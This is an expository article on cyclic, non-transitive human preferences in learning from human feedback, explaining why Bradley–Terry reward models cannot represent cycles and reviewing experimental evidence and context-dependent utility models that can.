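# Context-dependent utility models for cyclic preferences in learning from human feedback

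## Why a single score cannot represent preferences that cycle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of on a goal that a programmer has written as a formula. Most of these judgments are comparisons in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. The standard method uses the comparisons to assign each output a number, called its utility, so that people prefer outputs with higher utilities. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of one number per output can reproduce their preferences. These preferences form a cycle, which makes them non-transitive. Context-dependent utility models instead let an output's value vary with the output it is compared against, or with what the judge cares about at the time.

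### Learning from comparisons

Many goals are hard to express as a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. It is not clear what quantity such a robot should maximise, and systems trained on a badly chosen quantity tend to find loopholes in it. People could grade each action with a number, but they find it hard to do so consistently. Choosing between two examples is easier. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that people can also reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

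Training then runs in a loop. The system produces some behaviour, and software selects pairs to show to a person, who picks one from each pair. For a robot, a pair might be two short clips of movement; for a language model, it is usually two responses to the same prompt. A reward model, typically a neural network, learns from many such choices to score each output. For a robot, the model scores each step, and a clip's utility is the sum of these scores, often with later steps discounted. Finally, the policy, the part of the system that decides what to do, trains on the scores. The loop can then start again with behaviour from the new policy.

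For language models, training usually maximises the policy's average score minus a penalty, β × KL(policy, starting model). KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In this set-up, people's choices affect the policy only through the scores, so the policy cannot learn anything about the choices that the scores leave out.

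### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual bridge from choices to scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If u(x) is the utility of option x, the chance that a person picks x over y is

P(x beats y) = σ(u(x) − u(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A utility gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. Because only gaps matter, adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction. Cattelan (2012) explains in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that analysts therefore have to fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting one option's utility to zero.

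Fitting the model means choosing the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(u(chosen) − u(rejected)), and fitting minimises the total. Suppose x has utility 1.2 and y has 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 people in 100 will pick x. If the next person picks x, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If they pick y, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the fit moves the two utilities closer together. If 69 of 100 judgments of this pair favour x, the total loss is lowest when the gap is log(69/31), or 0.8. This logarithm of the odds that x wins is called the pair's log-odds. In the Bradley–Terry model, every pair's log-odds is the difference between the two items' utilities.

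It takes three lines to show that such utilities cannot reproduce a cycle:

1. A over B requires u(A) > u(B), and B over C requires u(B) > u(C).
2. Hence u(A) > u(C).
3. But C over A requires u(C) > u(A), which contradicts line 2.

This restriction does not depend on the logistic function or the size of the neural network. For a given prompt, a reward model with far more parameters still assigns A the same number whether it is compared with B or C. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy directly from the comparisons without a reward model, has the same restriction. As Xing (2026) notes in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, it keeps the Bradley–Terry link between choices and utilities.

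Xing also states the exact condition under which scores exist. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the utility gaps u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) add up to zero whatever the utilities are. So for scores to exist, the log-odds must also add up to zero around every loop of compared options. Conversely, if they do, and the comparisons link all the options, then there are scores that fit the probabilities exactly. In a preference cycle, all three log-odds are positive, so their sum cannot be zero.

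### What the fit returns on a cycle

When the data contain a cycle, fitting software still returns the scores that fit best, without reporting an error. If 80% of judgments favour A over B, 80% favour B over C and 80% favour C over A, with equally many judgments of each pair, the fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every choice.

The loss is at its minimum when each option's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Here A wins 80% of its comparisons with B and 20% of those with C, so it wins half overall, as do B and C. Equal scores predict these totals, and they are the only solution because the loss has a single minimum once the scale is fixed. The average loss per comparison is then 0.69, the same as for a coin flip, while a model that predicted the three probabilities correctly would reach 0.50.

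The reward model would also give equal scores to three outputs that nobody could tell apart, so it treats an 80% preference as indifference. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula for the penalised training step in which an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(η × score), where η sets the size of the step. With equal scores, all three outputs get the same multiplier, so training leaves their relative frequencies unchanged, even though people gave clear answers about every pair.

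Data are rarely this symmetric, so the fit usually keeps part of the pattern. Xing shows that when choices are close to 50–50, the Bradley–Terry fit keeps the part of the log-odds that some set of scores could produce and discards the cyclic remainder. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, start from the same kind of split but estimate the cyclic part.

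For the language-model experiments in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four datasets of deliberately cyclic preferences and trained Bradley–Terry reward models on them. They report accuracies of 50.0% on one dataset and between 61.6% and 62.9% on the other three, which their abstract likens to random guessing. A model can score up to 67% on balanced cyclic data with a single fixed ranking, so the higher figures do not mean that these reward models captured the cycle. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, the ranking A, B, C gets two of the three pairs right and misses only C over A. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B also get two right.

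### Stochastic transitivity

Since people do not choose the same way every time, transitivity needs a version for probabilities. Statisticians use several, and Cattelan lists the standard ones. Suppose that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Then the choice probabilities satisfy

- weak stochastic transitivity if A beats C at least half the time;
- moderate stochastic transitivity if A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the other two probabilities;
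- strong stochastic transitivity if A beats C at least as often as the larger of the two.

A cycle of majorities violates even weak stochastic transitivity. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because when A is preferred to B and B to C, the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, and so is at least as large as either.

Some data between those extremes contain no cycle but still fit no set of scores. The following probabilities are based on an example from Xing, in which A is the best option and C the worst, but judges can easily see the difference only between B and C.

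| Pair | Observed share choosing the first | Share predicted by the Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 47% |
| B or C | 88% | 75% |
| A or C | 60% | 73% |

Every majority is consistent with the ranking A, B, C. The weak condition holds, and the moderate condition only just holds. The strong condition fails because A beats C in 60% of judgments and the condition requires at least 88%. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still, because given the first two rows, A would have to beat C in 92% of judgments.

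With equally many judgments of each pair, the fitted scores are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, which contradicts both the 60% majority and the truth. This happens because the fit has to match the win totals, and B collects 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 wins for every two comparisons, while A collects only 1.20. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favour B. Single scores can therefore give the wrong ranking well before the majorities form a cycle, and checking for cycles would not reveal the error.

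### Where cycles come from

Chance alone can produce a cycle. Suppose three options are equally good and each pair is judged once, so that each judgment is a coin flip. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles (A over B over C over A, and the reverse), so a quarter of such triples will look non-transitive even though the underlying preferences are not cyclic. Repeating the judgments removes these chance cycles if a single set of utilities lies behind the choices and no two are equal, because the observed majorities then settle into one ranking as labels accumulate.

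Pooling people who disagree can produce a cycle that more labels will not remove. If one judge ranks the options A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century, and it applies to preference datasets because they commonly merge labels from many annotators. Xing found a cyclic component in public votes on chatbots, but warns that mixing annotators and prompts could explain it. When pooling causes the cycle, the natural fix is to model each judge separately, since a single utility would fit each judge's ranking.

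That repair fails when a single person judges different pairs on different features. Cattelan describes this as a case where options have several aspects of interest "and different aspects prevail in different comparisons." Someone choosing between chatbot answers might prefer A to B because B contains an obvious factual mistake, B to C because C is four pages long, and C to A because A is rudely curt. These judgments may not be errors, and the same person might repeat all of them next week. Lambert also says that preferences depend on context and framing, and that they are sometimes non-transitive when the choice is complex.

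The three origins can produce the same data. A 75% win rate for A over B could mean that three-quarters of the annotators consistently prefer A, or that every annotator wavers between the two. Similarly, a large cycle could come from annotators who disagree with each other or from one person whose criteria shift. Telling the origins apart requires repeated judgments and a record of who made each one. The distinction matters for training because it is sensible to average away a cycle caused by chance in sampling, but not one that reflects someone's stable reasons.

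### Adding the context to the utility

A context-dependent utility, written u(x; c), gives option x a value that also depends on a context c. Context is anything besides the option itself that affects how people value it, such as the rival option, a priority the user has stated, the situation, or the judge's unstated goal. When the context is the rival, the choice rule becomes P(x beats y) = σ(u(x; y) − u(y; x)), and the three-line proof no longer works because A's value against B and A's value against C are now separate numbers. When the context is a priority such as accuracy or brevity, each fixed priority can still give a ranking without cycles, and a cycle appears only when comparisons made under different priorities are combined. If every pair may have its own unrelated utilities, the model can match any table of choices but predicts nothing about a pair that nobody has judged, so a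 useful model has to restrict how u depends on c.

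## How often comparison data contain real cycles

Context-dependent utility models have more parameters than models that give each option a single score, so they are worth fitting only if people's choices contain cycles that noise and pooling across people cannot explain. Detecting such cycles requires repeated judgments from the same person. Psychologists collected such judgments on gambles decades before anyone trained a reward model.

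### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles. He built five gambles, each offering a chance to win a sum of money and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

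Tversky printed the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected some people to ignore such a small difference and go for the bigger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in the chance of winning is easy to see between a and e, so he expected the same people to choose e over a, which would complete a cycle.

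Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who picked the gamble with the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and the one with better odds when choosing between gambles a and e. These eight returned weekly for five weeks and judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers.

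Six of the eight subjects violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. Subject 1 chose a over c in 70% of trials, c over e in 60%, and e over a in 85%. All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random choices would have produced cycles in both directions equally often. One student described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had imagined it. When asked whether it might make his choices intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

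This does not show how common cycles are. Tversky wrote that he was asking whether reliable cycles can be produced at all, not whether people's preferences are transitive in general. The results also depended on how the gambles were spaced. Among 36 new students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps in the odds and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes. Someone choosing at random would meet the criterion with probability 5/32, so chance alone would give five or six students out of 36, and only the original gambles clearly exceeded that.

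### A ranking that changes from trial to trial

One person's majority choices can cycle for the same reason that a group's can. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places. Over the term, she picks the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two-thirds of the time. She always picks the nearer place, but she teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking of the places changes with the building but is never cyclic.

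The adviser's choices follow a mixture model, in which each choice comes from one of several rankings, picked with fixed probabilities. Such a model limits how strong a cycle can be. Since any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, averaging over rankings gives

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2.

The adviser's three probabilities of two-thirds add up to 2, which is exactly the limit. A cycle of three 80% preferences adds up to 2.4, so no mixture of rankings can produce it. Conversely, with up to five options and no ties allowed, some mixture of rankings fits the probabilities exactly if every triple respects the limit in both directions.

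Subject 1's choices among a, c and e add up to 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15, which is over the limit. But each pair was judged only 20 times, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that chance would produce deviations this large about a third of the time (p = 0.34). Six of Tversky's eight subjects went over the limit somewhere, but only one did so significantly. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky's own test used the wrong reference distribution, and that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under the right one.

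Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates. They converted Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars and added two more sets of gambles, one with equal average winnings and one with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Each person again judged every pair 20 times. Two of the 54 data sets, both from the same person, significantly violated the mixture model. A test with a 5% error rate would flag two or three by chance.

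I would not conclude from this that nobody has cyclic preferences.

The mixture test can miss a real cycle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the wrong option in 40% of trials, will show each preference in 60% of the data. These proportions sum to 1.8, so the person passes the test. The mixture model also fits the data from Tversky's subjects, but it doesn't explain why their violations all ran in the direction he had predicted.

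This dispute matters less for reward models than it might seem. Even if every cycle comes from a changing ranking, giving each place a single score cannot reproduce the adviser's choices, whereas a utility that depends on the building she is in reproduces them exactly.

### How many cycles noise produces

If every comparison were a coin flip, a quarter of triples would form cycles by chance. Real differences between the options lower that share, but not to zero. The table below assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right and that people prefer A to B by the same margin as B to C. The chance of an apparent cycle is the chance of observing A over B, B over C and C over A, plus the chance of observing all three reversed.

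| True preference for A over B, and for B over C | Apparent cycles, one judgment per pair | Apparent cycles, majority of five judgments per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 22% | 16% |
| 70% | 15% | 5% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A dataset with one judgment per pair could show cycles in 15% of its triples even though a single score per option explains it perfectly. Collecting more judgments per pair removes these cycles quickly when the options' scores are far apart and slowly when they are close.

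The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far choices are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of 102 options in a strict order, where reversing one pair of options two places apart creates a single cycle, but reversing the top and bottom options creates 100. Their experiment shows the same problem. They split each person's choices within a set of gambles into 20 rounds of ten pairs, which gives 200 triples. Choosing by coin flip would make about 50 of these cyclic, and the observed counts ran from 0 to 55. The person who significantly violated the mixture model did so in two sets, with 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while the choices of the person with 55 fit the model well.

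### Counts in preference datasets

*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) counts three-way cycles in seven public datasets. Five contain preferences (two on sushi, and one each on jokes, films and an election), and two contain video game results. The average number of records per possible pair shows how much evidence supports each dataset's count.

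| Dataset | Options | Records per pair | Reported rate of three-way cycles | Options in at least one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi A | 10 | 2,222 | 0% | 0 |
| Election | 16 | 369 | 0.44% | 6 |
| Jester (jokes) | 100 | 180 | 1.77% | 97 |
| Street Fighter IV | 35 | 8 | 23.86% | 34 |
| Sushi B | 100 | 5 | 26.87% | 92 |
| MovieLens (films) | 1,682 | 0.1 | 0.19% | 1,130 |
| Dota | 757 | 0.04 | 97.58% | 550 |

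Cycles are rare in datasets with more than a hundred records per pair, and the high rates all come from datasets with fewer than ten, which is the pattern noise would produce. The two sushi datasets are the clearest example because the people in them ranked sushi by preference. An individual's ranking cannot contain a cycle, so the cycles in Sushi B must come from having too few records per pair or from pooling people who disagree.

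The percentages are not usable estimates of how often preferences cycle. Duan and colleagues define the rate as a share of all possible directed loops. Each triple has two such loops (A over B over C over A, and the reverse), but at most one can occur. If every pair among 100 options has one winner, at most about 26% of the triples can be cyclic, so the rate cannot exceed about 13%. The table gives 26.87% for Sushi B, which has 100 options. Tied or missing pairs may account for the excess.

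A better test is whether a model that can represent cycles predicts new choices more accurately than one that cannot. On Sushi B, Duan and colleagues' model predicted 65.9% of held-out choices correctly, against 65.8% for Bradley–Terry. On Street Fighter IV, the gain was about a quarter of a percentage point. Both differences are smaller than the variation between test runs, so most of the apparent cycles in these two datasets probably do not recur in new data.

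Votes on AI systems are closer to the data that reward models learn from. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare the outputs of two AI models and vote for the better one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examines seven tables of win rates between AI models, five of them from Chatbot Arena. In every table, one model beat each of the others in a majority of votes, but strong stochastic transitivity failed in all seven tables and weak stochastic transitivity failed in four. A table can contain a cycle and still have a clear best option. In one table of chatbot votes, GPT-4 beat every rival, while three much weaker models (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy) formed a cycle.

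Some of these cycles are very weak. In one cycle among the image generators, which Gharat and colleagues label with letters, B beat D with 52% of the votes, D beat C with 52%, and C beat B with 51%. Distinguishing 52% from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 votes on that pair, and distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 9,600. Gharat and colleagues give no margins of error, and for the chatbot table they required only one vote per pair. Even a cycle backed by enough votes could come from pooling votes.

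The most important measurement for RLHF would have each annotator compare three AI responses in all three possible pairs and repeat every judgment. None of these counts comes from an annotator who compared all three pairs of AI responses even once. The gamble experiments have the right design, but Tversky chose his gambles to produce cycles, so their rates are weak evidence of how often judgments of chatbot answers form cycles.

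### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and a model can easily judge all three pairs. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, did this with three models from 2024 and 2025, using questions that need several sentences of explanation. GPT-4o's choices violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4-Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash's in 15.3%.

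These rates are well below what random choices would give. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two choices allow a cycle, as when A beats B and B beats C. If the rates are shares of the testable triples, random choices would produce cycles 50% of the time. There is no human rate to compare them with, because most of the dataset's human labels come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preferred comment is the one with the higher vote score, and preferences that follow a score cannot cycle.

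Random slips are also less likely to explain cycles in these models' choices than in people's. Jahan and colleagues used the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, and took the majority of three runs. A stable bias can still produce cycles. If a judge cannot tell three answers apart and always picks the one shown first, its choices will form a cycle when it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, agreement with the human labels fell by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama, but rose by 0.5 for GPT-4o. Gemini and Llama also had more cycles than GPT-4o, but three models are too few to establish a link.

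Presentation order is unlikely to explain all violations of transitivity. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) varied the order and still found violations in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the judge, and in 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter model. They counted every case in which A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C, which includes ties between A and C as well as cycles.

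Their main experiment compared pairwise judging with pointwise judging, in which the model scores each answer separately, here from 1 to 7. After recording which of two answers each judge preferred, they rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, with instructions to leave its factual content unchanged. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on separate scores.

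A second test used pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges were told to consider only the formatting. When they scored the answers separately, they rated the two equal in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although ties were allowed. Direct comparison thus led the judges to form preferences based on differences they should have ignored. Such preferences can cycle if tone decides one pair and length another.

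Pointwise judging rules out cycles, which makes it attractive when the criterion is clear, as with a formatting rule. But it would also hide any cycle that arose because a judge had good reasons to use different criteria in different comparisons. The absence of cycles in pointwise scores is therefore no evidence that the underlying preferences are transitive.

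## How a utility that depends on context produces a cycle

A judge who applies different criteria in different comparisons can produce a cycle without making a single mistake. To describe such a judge, let c stand for the context, for instance the criterion the judge is using. The chance that x beats y in that context is

P(x beats y | c) = σ(u(x; c) − u(y; c)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with utilities that may depend on the context c. When c is fixed, each option has one utility, so the three-line proof that rules out cycles applies, and choices satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity.

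A cycle can appear once c varies, which can happen in two ways. The context may differ between pairs, so that the judge compares A with B in one context and B with C in another. Or it may differ between judgments of the same pair, while the data show only how often each option won. In that case the observed win rate is an average over contexts,

P(x beats y) = Σ_c p(c) σ(u(x; c) − u(y; c)),

where p(c) is the share of judgments made in context c. Neither kind of variation guarantees a cycle. If every context ranks the options in the same order, the majority choices follow that order too, whichever context applies to which pair. A cycle needs at least two contexts that disagree about the ranking.

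### Three replies, three features

Suppose an AI system has written three replies to the same prompt, with these scores:

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Each column gives the replies' utilities in a context where only that feature matters. A judge who cares only about accuracy ranks them A, C, B. One who cares only about warmth ranks them B, A, C, and one who cares only about brevity ranks them C, B, A.

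Now suppose the judge decides each pair on the feature where the two replies differ most. A and B differ by 3 points in accuracy, 2 in warmth and 1 in brevity, so the judge goes by accuracy and picks A with probability σ(3), or 95.3%. B and C differ most in warmth, which favours B. C and A differ most in brevity, which favours C, so the three preferences form a strong cycle.

A second judge picks one of the three features at random for each judgment, regardless of the pair. A beats B 95.3% of the time on accuracy, 11.9% on warmth and 26.9% on brevity. Overall, A wins 44.7% of the time, so B now beats A. Each reply has the same three scores, shifted by one feature, so the same happens for the other two pairs and the cycle runs in the opposite direction.

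A third judge averages the utilities over all three features before choosing. Every reply averages 4/3, so this judge is indifferent.

| How the judge decides | Chance that A beats B, that B beats C, and that C beats A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On the most different feature | 95.3% each | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| On one feature picked at random | 44.7% each | B over A, A over C, C over B |
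| On the average of all three features | 50% each | Three-way tie |

Averaging choices gives a different result from averaging utilities because the logistic function flattens out as the difference in utility grows. A's 3-point lead in accuracy puts its chance of winning 45 percentage points above 50%. Its 2-point deficit in warmth puts that chance 38 percentage points below 50%, and its 1-point deficit in brevity puts it 23 below. A big lead on one feature therefore raises the average chance of winning less than two smaller leads with the same total.

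If each pair is judged equally often, every reply wins half its comparisons in all three cases, so a Bradley–Terry fit is the same for a cycle and its reverse.

The two cycles also differ in strength. If the feature scores counted three times as much, the second judge's majorities would grow from 55.3% to 65.0%, but they could never exceed two-thirds. Whenever the context is drawn independently of the pair, the three win rates around a loop add up to at most 2, as in the mixture model. The first judge's win rates add up to 2.86, which is possible only if the context depends on the pair. The second judge's weaker cycle is easy to miss, since distinguishing 55.3% from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 340 judgments of each pair.

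### Where the context comes from

In the first judge's case, the context is the pair of replies being compared. The dataset records that pair but not how it changes the utilities, so a model has to supply a rule for this, such as "the feature on which the two replies differ most determines their utilities".

A context can also be a priority the user has stated, such as "keep it short", or a situation the system can observe, such as the user reading on a phone. If the dataset records the context, an analyst can split the comparisons by context and fit utilities to each part. This removes any cycle that arose only from mixing contexts.

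A hidden context, such as a goal that an annotator never mentioned, influenced the judgment but is missing from the data. The data can't be split by this context, so a model has to infer it from patterns in the choices, as mixture models do.

All three kinds of context can produce the same table of win rates. If a company's guidelines tell annotators to compare A with B on accuracy, B with C on warmth, and C with A on brevity, the annotators will produce the first judge's cycle exactly. The context is stated if the dataset includes the guidelines and hidden if someone has deleted them.

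Changing the annotators' instructions can distinguish these explanations, while collecting more votes of the same kind cannot. If annotators chose A over B because the guidelines asked for accuracy, telling them to judge on brevity should make B win 73% of the time. If they always decide on the feature where A and B differ most, A will still win 95% of the time.

### Tversky's additive difference rule

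The second and third judges treat every pair alike, while the first changes criterion from pair to pair. Tversky proposed a rule that can produce either cycle with a judge who considers every feature in every comparison. The judge takes the difference between the options on each feature, applies a function φ to it, and adds up the results. Option x beats y if

Σ φ(x_k − y_k) > 0,

where x_k is the value of x on feature k. The function φ is increasing, and a deficit counts exactly as much against an option as a lead of the same size counts for it. Tversky allowed a different φ for each feature, but a single one is enough here. The rule is a context-dependent utility with the rival as the context: setting u(x; y) to half of Σ φ(x_k − y_k) makes u(x; y) − u(y; x) equal to the full sum.

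The shape of φ determines the direction of the cycle. A leads B by 3 points on accuracy but trails by 2 on warmth and 1 on brevity, which gives the following sums.

| Shape of φ | Example | Sum for A against B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnifies large differences | Cube of the difference | 27 − 8 − 1 = 18 | A |
| Linear | The difference itself | 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 | Tie |
| Compresses large differences | Square root of its size, with the sign kept | 1.73 − 1.41 − 1 = −0.68 | B |

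The other two pairs give the same sums, so magnifying produces the first judge's cycle, compressing produces the second judge's, and a linear φ produces no cycle. Judging by the feature that differs most is the extreme case of magnifying, in which only the largest difference counts. Picking a feature at random yields the same majorities as the compressing function φ(d) = σ(d) − ½, because A's average win rate is below 50% exactly when the φ terms have a negative sum.

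Tversky wrote that most earlier explanations of cycles involved people shifting their attention between features and ignoring some of the information in each choice. The judge in his model uses all the information and can still have cyclic preferences. A cycle in preference data therefore doesn't prove that annotators overlooked a feature, and telling them to consider everything might not remove it.

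Tversky also proved that if options vary on three or more features, the additive difference rule is transitive only if every φ is linear, which reduces it to a rule with one score per option. With two features, it is transitive only if the two functions are the same apart from a change of units. Two features that share the same φ cannot produce a cycle, because φ(lead) is larger than φ(deficit) exactly when the lead is larger than the deficit. The example of the three replies therefore needs three features.

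Two features are enough to produce a cycle if the judge treats them differently. Tversky's example is an employer who prefers the more intelligent of two job applicants but, knowing that IQ tests are imprecise, ignores gaps of up to 3 points and chooses by experience instead. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126 and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because each has more experience. But the first and third are 6 points apart, so the employer prefers the third to the first. The φ for intelligence is zero for small gaps and outweighs experience for large ones.

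The theorem guarantees that a nonlinear φ produces a cycle somewhere among the options that the features allow, but any given three options may not form one. Tversky warned that such cycles could be very hard to find without knowing the shape of φ. A dataset may contain no cycles because it lacks the options that would form them.

Tversky also expected that how options are presented would influence which rule people use. He thought voters who heard one candidate speak on every issue before hearing the next would be more likely to form an overall score for each. In a debate that went issue by issue, they would be more likely to compare the candidates on each issue and then combine the results. He based this on how easy each comparison is and did not test it. If he was right, showing annotators two replies side by side, with a separate question for each feature, encourages judgments that can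 produce cyclic preferences.

There is some evidence that people's choices follow such a rule. The 2020 review *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* found that a version of the additive difference model fits most of the individual datasets it covers, many of which violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicts. It also found that many of the transitive patterns match a simpler strategy of deciding on one feature. A good fit does not establish that people add up transformed differences, because a judge who picks features at random can produce the same majorities.

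### When every pattern fits

An unrestricted u(x; y) can match any table of win rates, although it can only approach rates of exactly 0% or 100%. If, for each pair, x's utility in that context is the log-odds that x wins and y's is zero, the formula returns the observed win rate. With 100 options, this takes 4,950 numbers, one for each pair, whereas the Bradley–Terry model needs 99.

Such a model is a claim about how people judge only if it restricts u. The rule of the most different feature does this, and so does the salient feature model of Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*. Their model uses the same feature weights for every pair, and the pair determines only which features count.

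Restrictions make it possible to predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. For example, a fourth reply, D, might score 0 for accuracy, 0 for warmth and 4 for brevity. A judge who uses the feature on which two replies differ most will pick D over A 98% of the time, because for D and A that feature is brevity. A judge who picks a feature at random will choose D only 43% of the time.

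The additive difference rule also makes predictions that hold for every choice of φ. A reply that is better on all three features must win. If two replies are equally brief, making both longer by the same amount cannot change which one wins, because the difference in brevity is still zero. Annotators who consistently violated either prediction would refute the rule even if their choices contained no cycle.

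Much looser models can still make testable predictions. Pirlot and Bouyssou (2004) studied relatives of Tversky's model that don't require subtracting feature values and adding up the results, and worked out exactly which conditions on people's preferences characterise them. But a looser model allows more patterns of preference, so a dataset of the same size constrains predictions about the next comparison less.

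### Contextual utility in economics

Economists already use the term "contextual utility" for a model that cannot produce a cycle. Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, wanted a model of noisy choices between gambles in which a more risk-averse person always picks the safer of two comparable gambles more often. Models that turn a plain difference in value into a probability do not guarantee this. His solution divides the difference by the range of outcomes at stake. In logistic form,

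P(x beats y) = σ(λ × (V(x) − V(y)) / (V(best) − V(worst))),

where V(x) is the value of gamble x, V(best) and V(worst) are the values of the best and worst outcomes that either gamble could produce, and λ sets how precise the person's choices are. The idea comes from perception experiments, in which people confused the same musical tones more often when the experimenter used a wider range of tones.

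The divisor depends on the pair, so this is formally a context-dependent utility. But the divisor is always positive, so it can move a probability toward or away from 50% and never across it. The gamble with the higher V is always chosen more than half the time, and V gives each gamble a single number, so these majority choices can't form a cycle. Wilcox also limits his analysis to transitive theories of value.

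The model can still violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose V is a gamble's average winnings and λ is 20. Gamble X has a 52% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing, Y pays $50 for certain, and Z has a 40% chance of paying $60 and otherwise pays $40. Their average winnings are $52, $50 and $48.

| Pair | Difference in average | Range of outcomes | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
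| X or Y | $2 | $100 | 60% |
| Y or Z | $2 | $20 | 88% |
| X or Z | $4 | $100 | 69% |

The majorities follow the ranking X, Y, Z, but the strong condition would require X to beat Z at least 88% of the time. Data like these are a reason to make the noise, but not the preferences, depend on the pair. Wilcox (2015) later compared his model with others in which the context affects only the error.

The same reasoning applies to hidden contexts that only change how careful a judge is. A tired annotator chooses more randomly than a rested one, but if both have the same ranking, the majority of their pooled votes still favors the higher-ranked option in every pair. A context can produce a cycle only if it reverses at least one preference, rather than just making preferences weaker or stronger.

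### Cycles that depend on the description

Whether preferences count as cyclic can depend on how fully outcomes are described. In regret theory, which Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) classify as an additive difference model, people care about both what they get and what they would have got from the option they turned down. Critics object that such utilities can violate transitivity. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that this depends on whether the outcome includes what would have happened otherwise.

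Their example has three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. Lottery a pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery b pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery c pays 3, 5 or 7. The chooser picks one of two lotteries, which are drawn independently, and wants only to get the larger prize. Lottery a pays more than b in five of the nine combinations, as does b against c and c against a. The chooser therefore prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, although all three lotteries pay 5 on average. Someone who cared only about average winnings would see a three-way tie, as with replies A, B and C when the judge averages the utilities.

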